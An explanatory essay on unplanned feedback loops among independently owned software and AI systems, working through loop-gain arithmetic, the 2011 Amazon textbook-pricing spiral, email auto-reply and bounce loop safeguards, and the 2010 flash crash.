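# Supersystems and unplanned feedback loops among independently built AI and software systems

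## What a supersystem is and when a feedback loop runs away

A supersystem is what results when people connect systems that others designed separately, and nobody is responsible for the whole. Each part usually has an owner, who built it for some purpose and tested it. The parts may be ordinary software, such as a retailer's pricing program or a cloud provider's database, or AI systems, including AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans, acts through software tools, reads the outcome and repeats.

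People build supersystems one integration at a time. An integration is any connection through which one system's output changes what another system does. Each one tends to make sense by itself, such as giving a pricing program fresher data or an agent access to a calendar. But once enough of them exist, one system's effects can pass through several others and return to it, forming a feedback loop. Many loops are harmless and some are useful, but a loop can also amplify a small disturbance on each pass until something breaks or runs out, and unplanned loops usually go unmonitored.

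### Existing terms for a whole without an owner

"Supersystem" has no settled technical meaning. The nearest established term is "system of systems". Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, noted that this term had no widely accepted definition either and proposed two tests. The parts must be able to do useful work on their own if the whole is taken apart (operational independence), and their owners must continue to run them separately, at least partly for their own purposes (managerial independence). An air defence network qualifies if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate without it. A single missile does not, however intricate it is, because nobody has a use for its motor alone. Maier does not test for size or geographic spread, and would classify an air defence network the same way whether it was on one ship or spread over hundreds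 of square miles. A later entry in SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering, titled *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, credits Maier with five "characteristics (not criteria)", including geographic distribution, but the 1998 paper uses only the two kinds of independence as criteria.

Maier then sorted systems of systems by who controls them. In a directed one, a central manager runs the whole for set purposes, and the parts could work alone but normally don't. In a collaborative one, a central body exists but cannot compel anybody. The Internet is the standard case, since the group that writes its technical standards cannot enforce them. A virtual one, such as the World Wide Web or a national economy, has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Maier used the word "supersystem" for this virtual type, which he said must rely on "relatively invisible mechanisms" to maintain its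 large-scale behaviour and may be deliberate or accidental. Newer accounts, such as IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*, add a fourth type, "acknowledged", where the whole has recognised objectives but its managers have limited authority over the parts.

The types matter because people misjudge which one they are in. Maier's example was the International Space Station, then in development. Different national agencies were building its components, and the rest could not stay in orbit without one particular Russian part, yet NASA, the integrating organisation, had little influence over whether that part arrived on time. He argued that builders who take a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe. Those who take a virtual system for a collaborative one may meet "very unexpected emergent behaviors", because new purposes can arise in a virtual system at any time. A supersystem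 in the sense used above is roughly a virtual system of systems that came about by accident, and the owners of its parts typically make the worse mistake of not thinking of it as a system.

A second established term, "ultra-large-scale system", comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. The US Army had asked the institute how to build systems with billions of lines of code. In *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems*, Feiler, Gabriel and colleagues (2006) answered that central engineering stops working beyond a certain complexity, and that such systems are more like cities than buildings. Many people build a city piece by piece, for their own reasons, while it is in use, and rules such as zoning laws keep it coherent though nobody designs the whole. They named Maier's virtual type as the closest match. No prime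 contractor is responsible for such a system, just as none is responsible for the Internet. They listed seven traits that come with scale: decentralised control, conflicting requirements, continuous change, mismatched parts, people as elements of the system, routine failure, and the need for new ways of buying and governing software.

Failure is routine in these systems because they perform so many operations. If a file transfer fails once in a million uses and the system makes a million transfers a day, a transfer fails on average every day. The term fits small cases badly, however, because two modest programs with different owners can form a supersystem, and a feedback loop between them can run away. One rival label, for AI in particular, is the "megasystem problem". The philosopher Susan Schneider used it in an interview with Big Think to describe AI systems that interact, train one another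 and perhaps collude. A feedback loop can run away without collusion, and its parts need not be AI.

### Gain, delay and limits

A reinforcing loop enlarges a change that enters it, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, while a balancing loop reduces the change, as a thermostat does. Loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a change, determines how strong either effect is.

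Suppose 100 extra requests enter a loop with a gain of 0.5. They cause 50 more, which cause 25, then 12.5, and so on, for a total of 200 including the original 100. For any gain *g* between 0 and 1, an initial push of *P* requests adds up to *P* / (1 − *g*). The same 100 requests add up to 1,000 at a gain of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The extra traffic always dies out at these gains, but when the gain is close to 1, the total is large and a slight change in the gain changes it greatly.

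When the gain is above 1, the total grows without limit. With a gain of 1.1, the push of 100 grows to about 259 after ten trips, and the running sum reaches about 1,853. The push doubles about every seven trips and passes a million after 97. The owners have about three months to intervene before then if a trip takes a day, but only about a minute and a half if it takes a second.

The gain of a loop is the product of the factors at each link. Suppose one company's program sends 13 messages for every 10 it receives, and another company's program answers 90 per cent of the messages it receives. Run alone, the first program multiplies its input once and stops, and the second shrinks its input. Connected in a ring, they have a gain of 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, so traffic grows by 17 per cent on each trip around the loop. Neither owner can calculate this gain from their own program's factor alone, which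 makes unplanned loops hard to spot.

The signs of the links multiply in the same way. A link that turns a rise into a fall is negative, and two negative links in one loop make it reinforcing. For example, a monitor might take slow servers out of service. More delay then leads to fewer servers in service, which leads to more delay on those that remain. Both links are negative, so delay keeps rising.

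Real growth eventually stops because a disk fills, a budget runs out or a queue reaches its maximum length. As the limit nears, the gain falls to 1 or lower, which is called saturation. Saturation ends the growth but doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since the full disk or empty budget may itself be the damage. The gain can also change as activity grows. A loop may have a gain of 0.6 on a quiet day and 1.2 when its servers are busy and every delayed request prompts a second attempt, so a test at low load can wrongly suggest that the loop won't run away.

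Balancing loops can also go wrong, usually because of delay. For example, a program might keep a pool of servers at its proper size by removing, each minute, half of the excess it measures. If the pool starts 100 machines too large and the measurements are current, the excess falls to 50, 25, 12.5 and on toward zero. If the measurements are three minutes old and everything else is the same, the pool stays 100 too large until minute three, because the readings still show no excess. The program then removes 50 machines a minute, and it continues after the excess is gone because the readings still show 100. By minute eight the pool is 125 machines short. The program then overcorrects the other way, and the pool is 150 too large by minute fifteen and 178 short seven minutes later. Each action was the right response to the reading the program had, but because the readings were late, each swing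 was larger than the last.

In this example, the program can avoid overshoot by removing a tenth of the measured excess each minute instead of half, though the pool then returns to its proper size slowly. More generally, the longer the delay, the more gently a balancing loop has to act, and somebody has to know the delay to choose the setting. Maier reported that the Internet's protocols, which let each node make its decisions locally, are "very prone to collective phenomena", and that engineers had to choose parameters carefully to keep the network from collapse. An accidental supersystem has no equivalent of the standards body that did this work for the Internet.

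### Loops, cascades and Perrow's two conditions

A cascade is a failure that passes from system to system without having to return to its origin. If a payment service stops, the shop that relies on it stops, and then so does the warehouse that takes orders from the shop. The damage can be enormous, but it stops spreading when no dependent systems are left to fail. A reinforcing loop needs only two systems, because they keep passing the disturbance back to each other. A cascade becomes a loop as soon as the last system to fail puts extra load on the first. The difference matters for repair, because cutting any single link ends a loop, while a cascade has many branches and the systems it brought down may stay down after the source recovers.

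Loops and cascades are both forms of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the connected whole that no part shows when run alone. Emergence is not alarming in itself, since any working system does things its components cannot do alone. The applications people run over the Internet are an example. But no amount of testing the parts one by one will reveal emergent behaviour.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow named two conditions under which such behaviour becomes dangerous. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. The other is tight coupling, where the links have so little slack or delay that a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In Perrow's scheme, a university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so its problems rarely spread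 fast. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. A nuclear power plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow claimed that such systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually, though other scholars dispute this.

How tightly systems are coupled is partly a choice, and the pool of servers shows that slack has a drawback. A delay between two systems gives people time to notice trouble, but inside a balancing loop it means that corrections are based on old measurements. Loosening the coupling is therefore sound advice for a reinforcing loop or a cascade, but may be poor advice for a control loop that depends on recent measurements.

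### Why integration outruns review

Organisations generally review integrations one at a time. For example, one reviewer approves a pricing program's access to the stock database, another allows the database to take orders from a purchasing agent, and a third allows the agent to act on prices. Each approval can be correct, but together they create a feedback loop that nobody was responsible for reviewing.

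Counting the possible loops shows how far the work falls behind. The *simple_cycles* documentation page for NetworkX, a widely used network-analysis library, defines a simple cycle as a closed path in which no node appears twice. Two listings that differ only in their starting point count as the same cycle. If each of *n* systems can affect every other, there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose the *k* members of a loop. Those members can be listed in *k*! orders, but each loop appears *k* times among them, once for every starting point, so they form (*k* − 1)! distinct loops. The total number of possible loops is therefore the sum, for *k* from 2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × (*k* − 1)!.

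Four systems can form 6 loops of two members, 8 of three and 6 of four, for a total of 20. With more systems, the number of possible loops grows much faster than the number of connections.

| Systems | One-way connections | Possible loops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 84 |
| 6 | 30 | 409 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,112,073 |

A reviewer of ten systems has up to 90 one-way connections to check, but those connections can form more than a million loops. Some new connections complete many more loops than others. If 89 of the 90 connections already exist, adding the last one completes 109,601 loops, and the approval form doesn't show this.

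Real networks don't connect every system to every other, so the table gives upper limits. Sparse networks can still contain many loops. The manual for *johnson_cycles*, a program that counts loops, includes a sample network with 340 loops of three members and 11,743,500 of eight. Its file name suggests that it has 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, or about ten neighbours per node.

Most possible loops never carry a signal that matters. A weather service and a payroll program may be connected by a path that carries nothing important, and many real loops have a gain far below 1. The number of possible loops measures how many a reviewer would have to rule out, not how often things go wrong. A reviewer with a complete map of the connections doesn't need to list every loop, because a computer can check almost at once whether a proposed link would close one by searching for an existing path in the opposite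 direction. Getting that map is difficult because it would have to cover systems that belong to different organisations.

### Connections, and three remedies

Systems connect in three main ways, some easier to map than others. In a direct call, one program sends another a request and acts on the reply. Someone wrote code for the call, so a record of it usually exists. With a shared resource, two programs draw on the same server, network or pot of money, and heavy use by one leaves less for the other. Their owners may never have heard of each other. With shared data, one program writes something that another later reads, such as a market price, a web page, a database entry, or text that a developer uses to train a model.

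Maier repeated an old rule of systems architecture that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are both at the interfaces. When systems call each other directly, an engineer can apply this rule by working on the interface between them. But systems that share resources or data often have no interface designed to link them, and a feedback loop can run through what they share even if they never send each other messages.

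People propose three kinds of remedy for unplanned loops. The first is visibility, the ability to observe what passes between systems while they run. With it, someone could notice traffic growing by 17 per cent a trip, even without knowing why. The second is an inventory, a maintained list of systems, their owners and their connections, which the loop check needs. The third is architectural governance, or rules on how systems may be connected. It includes rate limits, which cap how much a system may send in a given time; separation, which keeps some systems apart altogether; and circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when a measured value crosses a limit.

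Another such rule is the hop limit. Each message carries a count of the systems it has passed through, and a system discards the message when the count gets too high. If a message can make only five trips round the loop with a gain of 1.1, the push of 100 adds up to about 772 and then stops growing. The rule works even if nobody knows the loop exists, provided every system on the way preserves the count, but a program that reads a message and writes a new one resets the count to zero.

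Inventories, monitoring and rules all have known weaknesses. Feiler and colleagues expected that information about how a very large system is configured "will never be completely accurate", which applies directly to inventories. They also judged existing monitoring methods far from adequate for systems of that size. Rules need someone with the authority to impose them. According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system may be able to demand changes to its parts, while in acknowledged and collaborative systems each part's owner decides. In a virtual system, there may be nobody to request changes.

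Rule-making is also a balancing loop with a delay. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current practice. Separation can erode too. The essay *Complex systems are hard to control* calls modularity, the division of a system into self-contained parts, almost impossible to achieve in complex systems because of interactions and feedback loops. Its example is the branches of the US government, which have found ways to assert power beyond their original scope. "Almost impossible" seems too strong for software, where an engineer can close a network connection. It fits better where systems are linked by a shared price or a shared body of text, which no single owner can switch off.

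## Two loops between strangers' programs, a book price and an automatic email reply

In April 2011 two booksellers' programs became linked in a loop through the price of a book, and neither owner stepped in for at least ten days. The book was *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 text on developmental biology, which had gone out of print. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a copy. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Amazon offered him 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

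Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out from the prices alone what the sellers' programs were doing. He described the pattern in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, has a copy of the post.

### A price that doubled every three days

A seller with the username profnath offered the cheaper copy, and bordeebook offered the more expensive one. Once a day, profnath's program set its price just below bordeebook's, at 0.9983 times that amount. Some hours later, bordeebook's program reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

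Suppose bordeebook's price is *B*. Profnath then sets its price to 0.9983 × *B*, and bordeebook resets its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *B*, or about 1.268 × *B*. The factor 1.268 is the loop gain. Both prices rose by about 26.8 per cent a round, and because 1.268 cubed is about 2.04, they doubled roughly every three rounds.

Eisen inferred these rules without seeing the sellers' programs, so they should be checked against the prices he saw. The table starts from bordeebook's price on the day he found the listing and applies both multipliers once per round.

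| Rounds since discovery | Price the two rules predict | Price Eisen reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

The early figures come from 1x57's *An explanation for the multi-million dollar books on Amazon*, which quotes Eisen's post at length. Eisen also noted that the two prices were within $5,000 of each other on the second day, and the pricing rules give a gap of $4,740. The price calculated for the tenth round differs from the real peak by about $41, which rounding in the multipliers can explain. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits ten daily rounds. These matches leave little doubt about the mechanism.

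For any two multipliers *a* and *b*, the gain is *ab*, and after *n* rounds a starting price *P* becomes *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ. The price rises if *ab* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

With profnath's multiplier of 0.9983, the break-even value of *b* is 1 / 0.9983, or about 1.0017. Any markup above 0.17 per cent would have sent the price upward, and bordeebook's was 27 per cent. If two sellers each undercut the other by 0.17 per cent, their prices fall by about 0.34 per cent a round and halve in about 204 rounds.

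The loop had probably been running for weeks when Eisen found it. If profnath's price began at $106.23, the figure it returned to afterwards, it would have taken about 41 rounds to reach $1.73 million, or around six weeks at one round a day. The starting price is a guess, but starting at $50 would add only three days.

### Why each rule made sense alone

A seller with a copy in stock wants to undercut its rivals by no more than it has to, and Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* relays roughly that reason for profnath's 0.9983. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since asking 27 per cent more than a rival for the same new book seems likely to put buyers off. Lu, in a forum thread also titled *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, quotes Eisen's preferred explanation that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had a better feedback record than profnath, so some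 buyers might pay extra to buy from it. If one did, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere and still make a profit, so a fixed markup over the rival's price is a reasonable rule. Both motives are guesses, though they fit the numbers.

The price spiral also depended on a thin market. Profnath's program evidently ignored used copies, because its price followed bordeebook's into the millions while a used copy cost $35.54. No one else was selling a new copy. If a third seller had offered one at a fixed $200, and profnath's program had undercut the cheapest rival, profnath's price would have stayed at $199.66 and bordeebook's at $253.69.

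This may be why online shops aren't full of such spirals, even though nearly any markup combined with a slight undercut has a gain above 1. Eisen still doubted that he had found the only case.

### What ended the climb, and what a price cap would have changed

Accounts differ on who corrected the price. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) both report that profnath noticed on 18 April and lowered it. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably spotted the prices and corrected them by hand. Either way, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times $106.23. So a person most likely changed only profnath's price, and bordeebook's program then lowered its own using the same rule that had raised it.

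Lowering the price would not have stopped the loop by itself. If profnath's rule had run again unchanged the next day, it would have set a price of $134.74, and the price would have started climbing again, passing a million dollars in about 39 days. Somebody presumably changed or switched off a rule as well.

Anyone with a web browser could watch both prices, but apparently the sellers weren't looking, and no one else had the job of doing so. Eisen wondered how long the climb would go on before the sellers noticed. It helped that the loop was slow. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day. Getting from $106 to the peak takes about 51 rounds, which is seven weeks at one round a day but 51 minutes at one a minute.

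Black Gate blamed the programs' lack of a built-in sanity check on prices. The simplest such check is a cap. If profnath's program had started at $106.23 with a cap of $500, it would have reached the cap on the seventh round, and bordeebook's price would have stopped at $635.29. A cap on either program limits both prices, and the seller who sets it doesn't need to know that the other seller uses a program.

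The $500 cap would not have produced a correct price. It is nearly five times what profnath later asked, so the book would still have been hard to sell. A cap is saturation at a level that somebody chose in advance, and it is more useful if reaching it also alerts a person. Choosing a sensible cap for every title is tedious for a seller with thousands of them, but a program could compute each one, for example as ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, which here would have been $355.40.

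Eisen also saw room for "mischief" in these rules. Bordeebook's price depended entirely on profnath's, so anyone who knew the formula and controlled profnath's listing could have set bordeebook's price to whatever they liked.

### Two mailboxes that answer each other

Email had the same kind of problem years earlier, and its engineers solved most of it without putting anyone in charge of the whole system. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, go on holiday on the same day, and each leaves a program running that answers every incoming message with an out-of-office notice. Ana's last message to Ben before she leaves triggers a notice from his program, which triggers one from hers, and so on until one of them returns. Each message produces one reply, so the gain is 1 and the traffic stays constant. If a round trip takes two seconds, each mailbox collects 43,200 notices a day.

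A gain above 1 is much worse. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, borrowed a programmers' term for it, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several more and each of those triggers the same fault. Suppose a mailing list has 500 members, 3 per cent of them are away, and their programs send absence notices to the whole list. One message draws 15 notices, those draw 225, and those draw 3,375. The messages themselves can also grow. In *Re: rfc 1123 issue*, posted to an engineers' mailing list, Naggum (1994) worried about messages that got bigger on each pass between two failing systems until they used up the network's capacity.

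The Internet's standards group, which cannot enforce its standards, published Moore's document as number 3834 in the Requests for Comments (RFC) series. A second document, *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), specifies the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which servers use to pass mail to one another. The defences in both documents rely on the structure of an email. An email has an envelope, which servers use to route it, and a message inside, which begins with a header, a list of labelled lines such as "From" and "Subject".

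### Marks, reply limits and bounces that cannot bounce

Moore defined a header line, Auto-Submitted, that programs use to mark messages no person sent. Its value is "auto-replied" on a direct response and "auto-generated" on mail that a program sends unprompted, such as a nightly report. An automatic responder should stay silent when it finds any value other than "no". An old program can therefore follow the rule even for values invented later. Moore noted that some widely deployed servers wrongly put "auto-generated" instead of "auto-replied" on their failure notices, but a responder that follows the rule stays silent either way.

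The mark ends the holiday loop after one notice, because Ana's program detects the mark on Ben's notice and doesn't reply. But this works only if both programs support the mark. If Ben's program writes and reads marks but Ana's does neither, her program replies to his marked notice with an unmarked one, and his program replies to that notice because it has no mark.

Moore's limit on repeat replies closes this gap. A program that sends absence notices should not send the same one to the same person more than once in several days, and he recommended seven days as the default. The limit stops this loop even if only one program follows it. If only Ben's program does, it sends a notice, Ana's program replies, and Ben's program finds in its records that it has already answered Ana this week. It doesn't reply again, so the exchange ends after two automatic messages.

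The limit requires the program to record whom it has answered, and it would fail against a sender that uses a new address each time. Moore therefore wanted several tests at once. In his example, a well-behaved holiday program doesn't answer mail that looks like spam or carries a virus, has an Auto-Submitted line, comes from someone it has answered in the past seven days, or doesn't name its owner among the recipients. The last test keeps it from answering mailing lists. The program also doesn't answer mail with the older label "Precedence" set to "list", "junk" or "bulk". That label was never standard and its meaning varies, but some programs that predate Moore's rules use it.

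Moore also specified that absence notices should go to the return address in the message's envelope, not to the addresses in "From" or "Reply-To". The receiving server copies this return address into the message as a line named Return-Path. A person may have set "Reply-To" to a mailing list, expecting that only people would reply, and a program cannot detect this. Sending each notice to a single address keeps the gain from rising above 1.

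Bounces, the notices that a server sends when it cannot deliver a message, need their own protection against loops. Suppose somebody sends a message to a mailbox that never existed, and the sender's own mailbox then closes. The receiving server sends a bounce, the bounce cannot be delivered either, and the sender's server bounces the bounce. Servers cannot just stop sending bounces, because a server that accepts a message takes responsibility for either delivering it or reporting the failure. Klensin solved this by requiring that every bounce have an empty return address on its envelope and that no server send a notice to an empty address, so a bounce cannot trigger another bounce. Moore extended the rule to automatic responders, which must not reply to an empty address and may use one as the return address on their own notices.

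In these documents, "must" is an absolute requirement and "should" allows exceptions for good reason. The bounce rules use "must", while the mark and the seven-day limit use "should", perhaps because someone may have a reason to want more notices but nobody has a reason to want endless bounces.

An undeliverable bounce may disappear, so the original sender never learns that the message failed. Klensin noted that some sites forward such notices to someone who can fix the fault, since a failed bounce usually indicates a problem with the mail system it was sent to.

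### Counting the hops

None of these defences covers a message that loops without anyone replying to it. Suppose Ana forwards her work mail to her home address and later, having forgotten this, forwards her home mail to work. A message then shuttles between the two servers. Klensin requires each server to add a line named Received, with its own name and the time, at the top of the message, and forbids mail programs to change or delete the Received lines already there. A server enforces a hop limit by counting these lines and rejecting a message that has too many.

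Klensin called this counting effective, "although rarely optimal", and advised a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines. With two servers and a threshold of 100, Ana's message makes about 50 round trips before a server rejects it. If each trip produces one copy, the loop is wasteful but harmless. If a faulty forwarding rule made two copies on every round trip, 50 trips would yield about 10¹⁵ copies, and the servers would fail long before the count reached its limit. A hop limit bounds the length of a loop, but the damage also depends on the gain.

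The case for a high threshold is that legitimate mail can pass through many servers. In *suspected mail loop - Not* (Vetterlein and Schlichting, 2023), an exchange on the mailing list for the mail server program Exim, Graeme Vetterlein found 29 Received lines, all apparently legitimate, in a message from IBM that had looked like a loop. Heiko Schlichting replied that his servers allow 50, and another participant added that 50 is also the default in Postfix, a rival program. That is half the minimum that Klensin recommended. A lower limit stops loops sooner but rejects more genuine mail, and each site sets its own.

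*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the successor to Klensin's 2008 text, still requires every server to detect and stop trivial loops. The IESG, the standards group's steering committee, announced its approval as a full Internet Standard in a notice titled *Protocol Action*.

### Why email needed no inventory and no overseer

Email as a whole has no owner, and nobody has a list of every mailbox with an automatic responder. Finding possible loops in advance would require that list and every forwarding rule, and both change every day. The standards don't depend on this information, because Ben's program can decide whether to reply by reading the message's header, looking at the return address and checking its own record of replies. It doesn't need any information about Ana's program.

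Nobody has to watch the traffic either, because each program makes its own decision. For the reply limit, the empty return address and the hop count, one program that follows the rules is usually enough to stop the loop. Sites can therefore adopt these measures gradually, and each one that does gets some protection at once, whatever its correspondents do.

Email needs a way to reach the people responsible for a fault, and it has one without a central directory. Klensin requires any system that relays or delivers mail to accept messages addressed to "postmaster". Moore similarly wanted notices from automatic services to come from an address that reaches the human maintainer, so that someone who receives an unwanted response can ask for a correction. Together, these addresses serve the same purpose as the list of owners in an inventory, and each owner maintains their own entry.

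The book price had none of this, because a price is just a number, with no header or record of where it came from. When profnath's program read $2,198,177.95, it could not tell from the figure that this was profnath's own price from the day before, marked up by 27 per cent. Amazon could have labelled prices that programs set. But sellers would have had little reason to follow a rule to ignore labelled prices, since they bought the programs to watch rivals. A price cap was the better remedy, because it needs no information from the other seller.

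### Where the email defences fail

They depend first on a shared standard that programmers have read. In *RFC 3834*, a French commentary on the standard of that name, Bortzmeyer (2007) complained that most automatic responders were the work of an intern who had read neither that standard nor, probably, any other RFC. He was exaggerating, but he cited a familiar problem, the absence notices that people get from strangers when they write to a mailing list. The standard was also slow to arrive. Moore traced the best early thinking to drafts from the mid-1990s that were never formally published. A later draft that defined the Auto-Submitted line passed its last round of comments, then stalled over objections he called "non-substantial". Moore's own document, RFC 3834, came out in 2004, a decade after Naggum's message about bounces.

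These safeguards also depend on honest marking. Moore warned that return addresses are easy to forge and that people can use responders to build mail loops on purpose. An attacker might send one responder a message that appears to come from another. Moore's limits reduce the harm, because each responder would answer once and then stop for a week, but he accepted that they could not prevent every attack. Klensin and Murchison (2026) wrote in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a draft companion to the new SMTP text, that Received lines are also easy to create and "do not warrant automatic trust". For loop control, fake extra lines do little damage, since they only make a server give up on a message too early. Missing lines are more dangerous, because a relay that deletes them hides the loop from other servers. The standard forbids this, but nobody enforces it.

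The third condition is that the message keeps its history. Forwarding preserves the hop count, but every reply starts a new one, so the count could never have stopped Ana's and Ben's notices. The history can also be lost when mail leaves the email system. A help desk program might turn a message into a ticket, and the ticket might prompt a second program to send a new email. That email will lack the original's mark, return address and count unless somebody wrote code to copy them. Moore's recommendations cover only Internet mail, not instant messages or texts. An AI agent that reads one message and writes another also loses the history, so the protocol that agents use would need its own hop count.

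The mark has another limitation, which matters more as programs exchange more messages with each other. It works by stopping programs from answering each other. This does no harm with holiday notices, because no program needs the information that Ben is away, but some programs exist to answer others. Moore mentioned information services that accept requests from other programs, and calendar services that respond to appointment requests by mail. He required responders that ask for replies to go to another responder to prevent loops, but he did not say how. Two programs negotiating a meeting have to answer each other, so they need a limit on the conversation itself, such as a maximum number of messages, after which a person has to look at the exchange.

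## The stock market flash crash of 2010 and the rules that followed

The book price took weeks to peak because the two sellers' programs acted only once a day. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs belonging to many firms pushed the main US share indices down and most of the way back up in about 36 minutes, starting at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by roughly 1,000 points, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *High-Frequency Trading*.

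In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. In September 2010, their staffs published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The report places the trigger of the crash in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which was a little over $50,000 at the time. The E-mini trades only on an exchange owned by CME Group, and its price usually moves before the prices of the shares in the index.

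### A program that sold faster when trading was busier

Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the joint report, that sellers were having difficulty finding buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, but it was widely thought to be Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The company owned a large portfolio of shares, and its sale of the futures would make money if the market fell further.

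Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the contracts that all traders had exchanged in the minute before. It had no price or time limit. Tying sales to volume is a sensible way to sell a lot without disturbing the market, provided that heavy trading means there are many buyers. On the three previous days, traders exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day between 9:30 a.m. and 4:15 p.m., or about 5,900 a minute. At that rate the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes, but on 6 May it finished in about twenty minutes.

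The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and try to hold very little at any moment. They soon had as many contracts as they were willing to hold, so they began reselling them, often to one another. Each resale raised the trading volume, although no long-term investor had bought anything. The higher volume then made the fund's program sell more contracts in the next minute. The joint report called the rapid passing of contracts between these firms a "hot-potato" effect.

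| Time (New York) | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they were holding, and trade nearly 140,000 in all |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange stops trading |
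| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to rise |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its earlier level |

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or 2,700 a minute. At that pace, it would have used up the buy orders left at 2:45:28 in about 23 seconds. The E-mini price fell 5.1 per cent between 2:32 and the halt, then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

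### How strong the volume loop was

According to the joint report, as summarised in the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the program's selling raised volume, the higher volume made the program sell faster, and the crash followed. The 9 per cent rule allows a rough check of how strong that loop could be.

Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. For each contract it sells, the program sells 0.09 × *h* more a minute later, so the loop gain is 0.09 × *h*. If the first buyer keeps the contract, the gain is 0.09 and the program adds about 10 per cent to ordinary volume. The loop runs away only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times.

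Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. If the loop had caused all of that increase, its gain would have been about 0.87, which means each contract changed hands between nine and ten times. The gain was probably lower, since other people had their own reasons to trade that afternoon. The loop could therefore have made the selling several times faster without growing without limit.

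Trading records alone are not enough to determine the real value of *h*. When a program meets a target of selling 9 per cent of trading volume, about 11 contracts are traded for each one it sells, whether its sales caused the other trades or followed them.

The recovery is also hard to explain if volume and sales were enough to push the price down. The program still had 40,000 contracts to sell at the halt and finished roughly seven minutes later, so it was selling more than 5,000 a minute while the price rose. By that explanation, the price should have fallen faster after the halt than before it. It rose because buyers had come back.

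### Safety pauses that removed buyers

Some buyers had stopped trading because of their own safety rules. Many trading firms use programs that pause when prices move unusually far or fast, since the cause may be bad data or a fault in the firm's own software. A person can check for these problems before the program restarts. For a single firm, pausing costs little and may prevent a ruinous loss.

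When many firms pause trading at once, they create another reinforcing loop. A sharp fall makes more firms pause, which leaves fewer buyers, so the price falls further. The monitor that takes slow servers out of service slows down the rest in the same way. Each firm had set its own limits and had no reason to know the others', so nobody could have predicted how many buyers would disappear after a fall of, say, 3 per cent.

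The stock exchanges' rules were not coordinated either. In slides for a joint meeting on 24 May 2010, the SEC and CFTC (2010) listed a rise in "liquidity replenishment points" between 2:00 and 2:30. These were limits at which the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in an individual stock to give people time to find buyers. Other exchanges kept trading the same stock, and orders could go to them even if they had few buyers. The slides also listed declarations of "self-help", in which one exchange stops sending orders to another that it considers too slow to respond.

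The fall reached individual shares through arbitrage, which is buying something in one market while selling its equivalent in another to profit from a price gap. When the E-mini fell below the value of the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought E-mini contracts and sold shares, or shares in funds that track the index. Those trades normally keep prices in line, but on 6 May they carried the selling from the futures exchange into the stock market, where many buyers had also paused.

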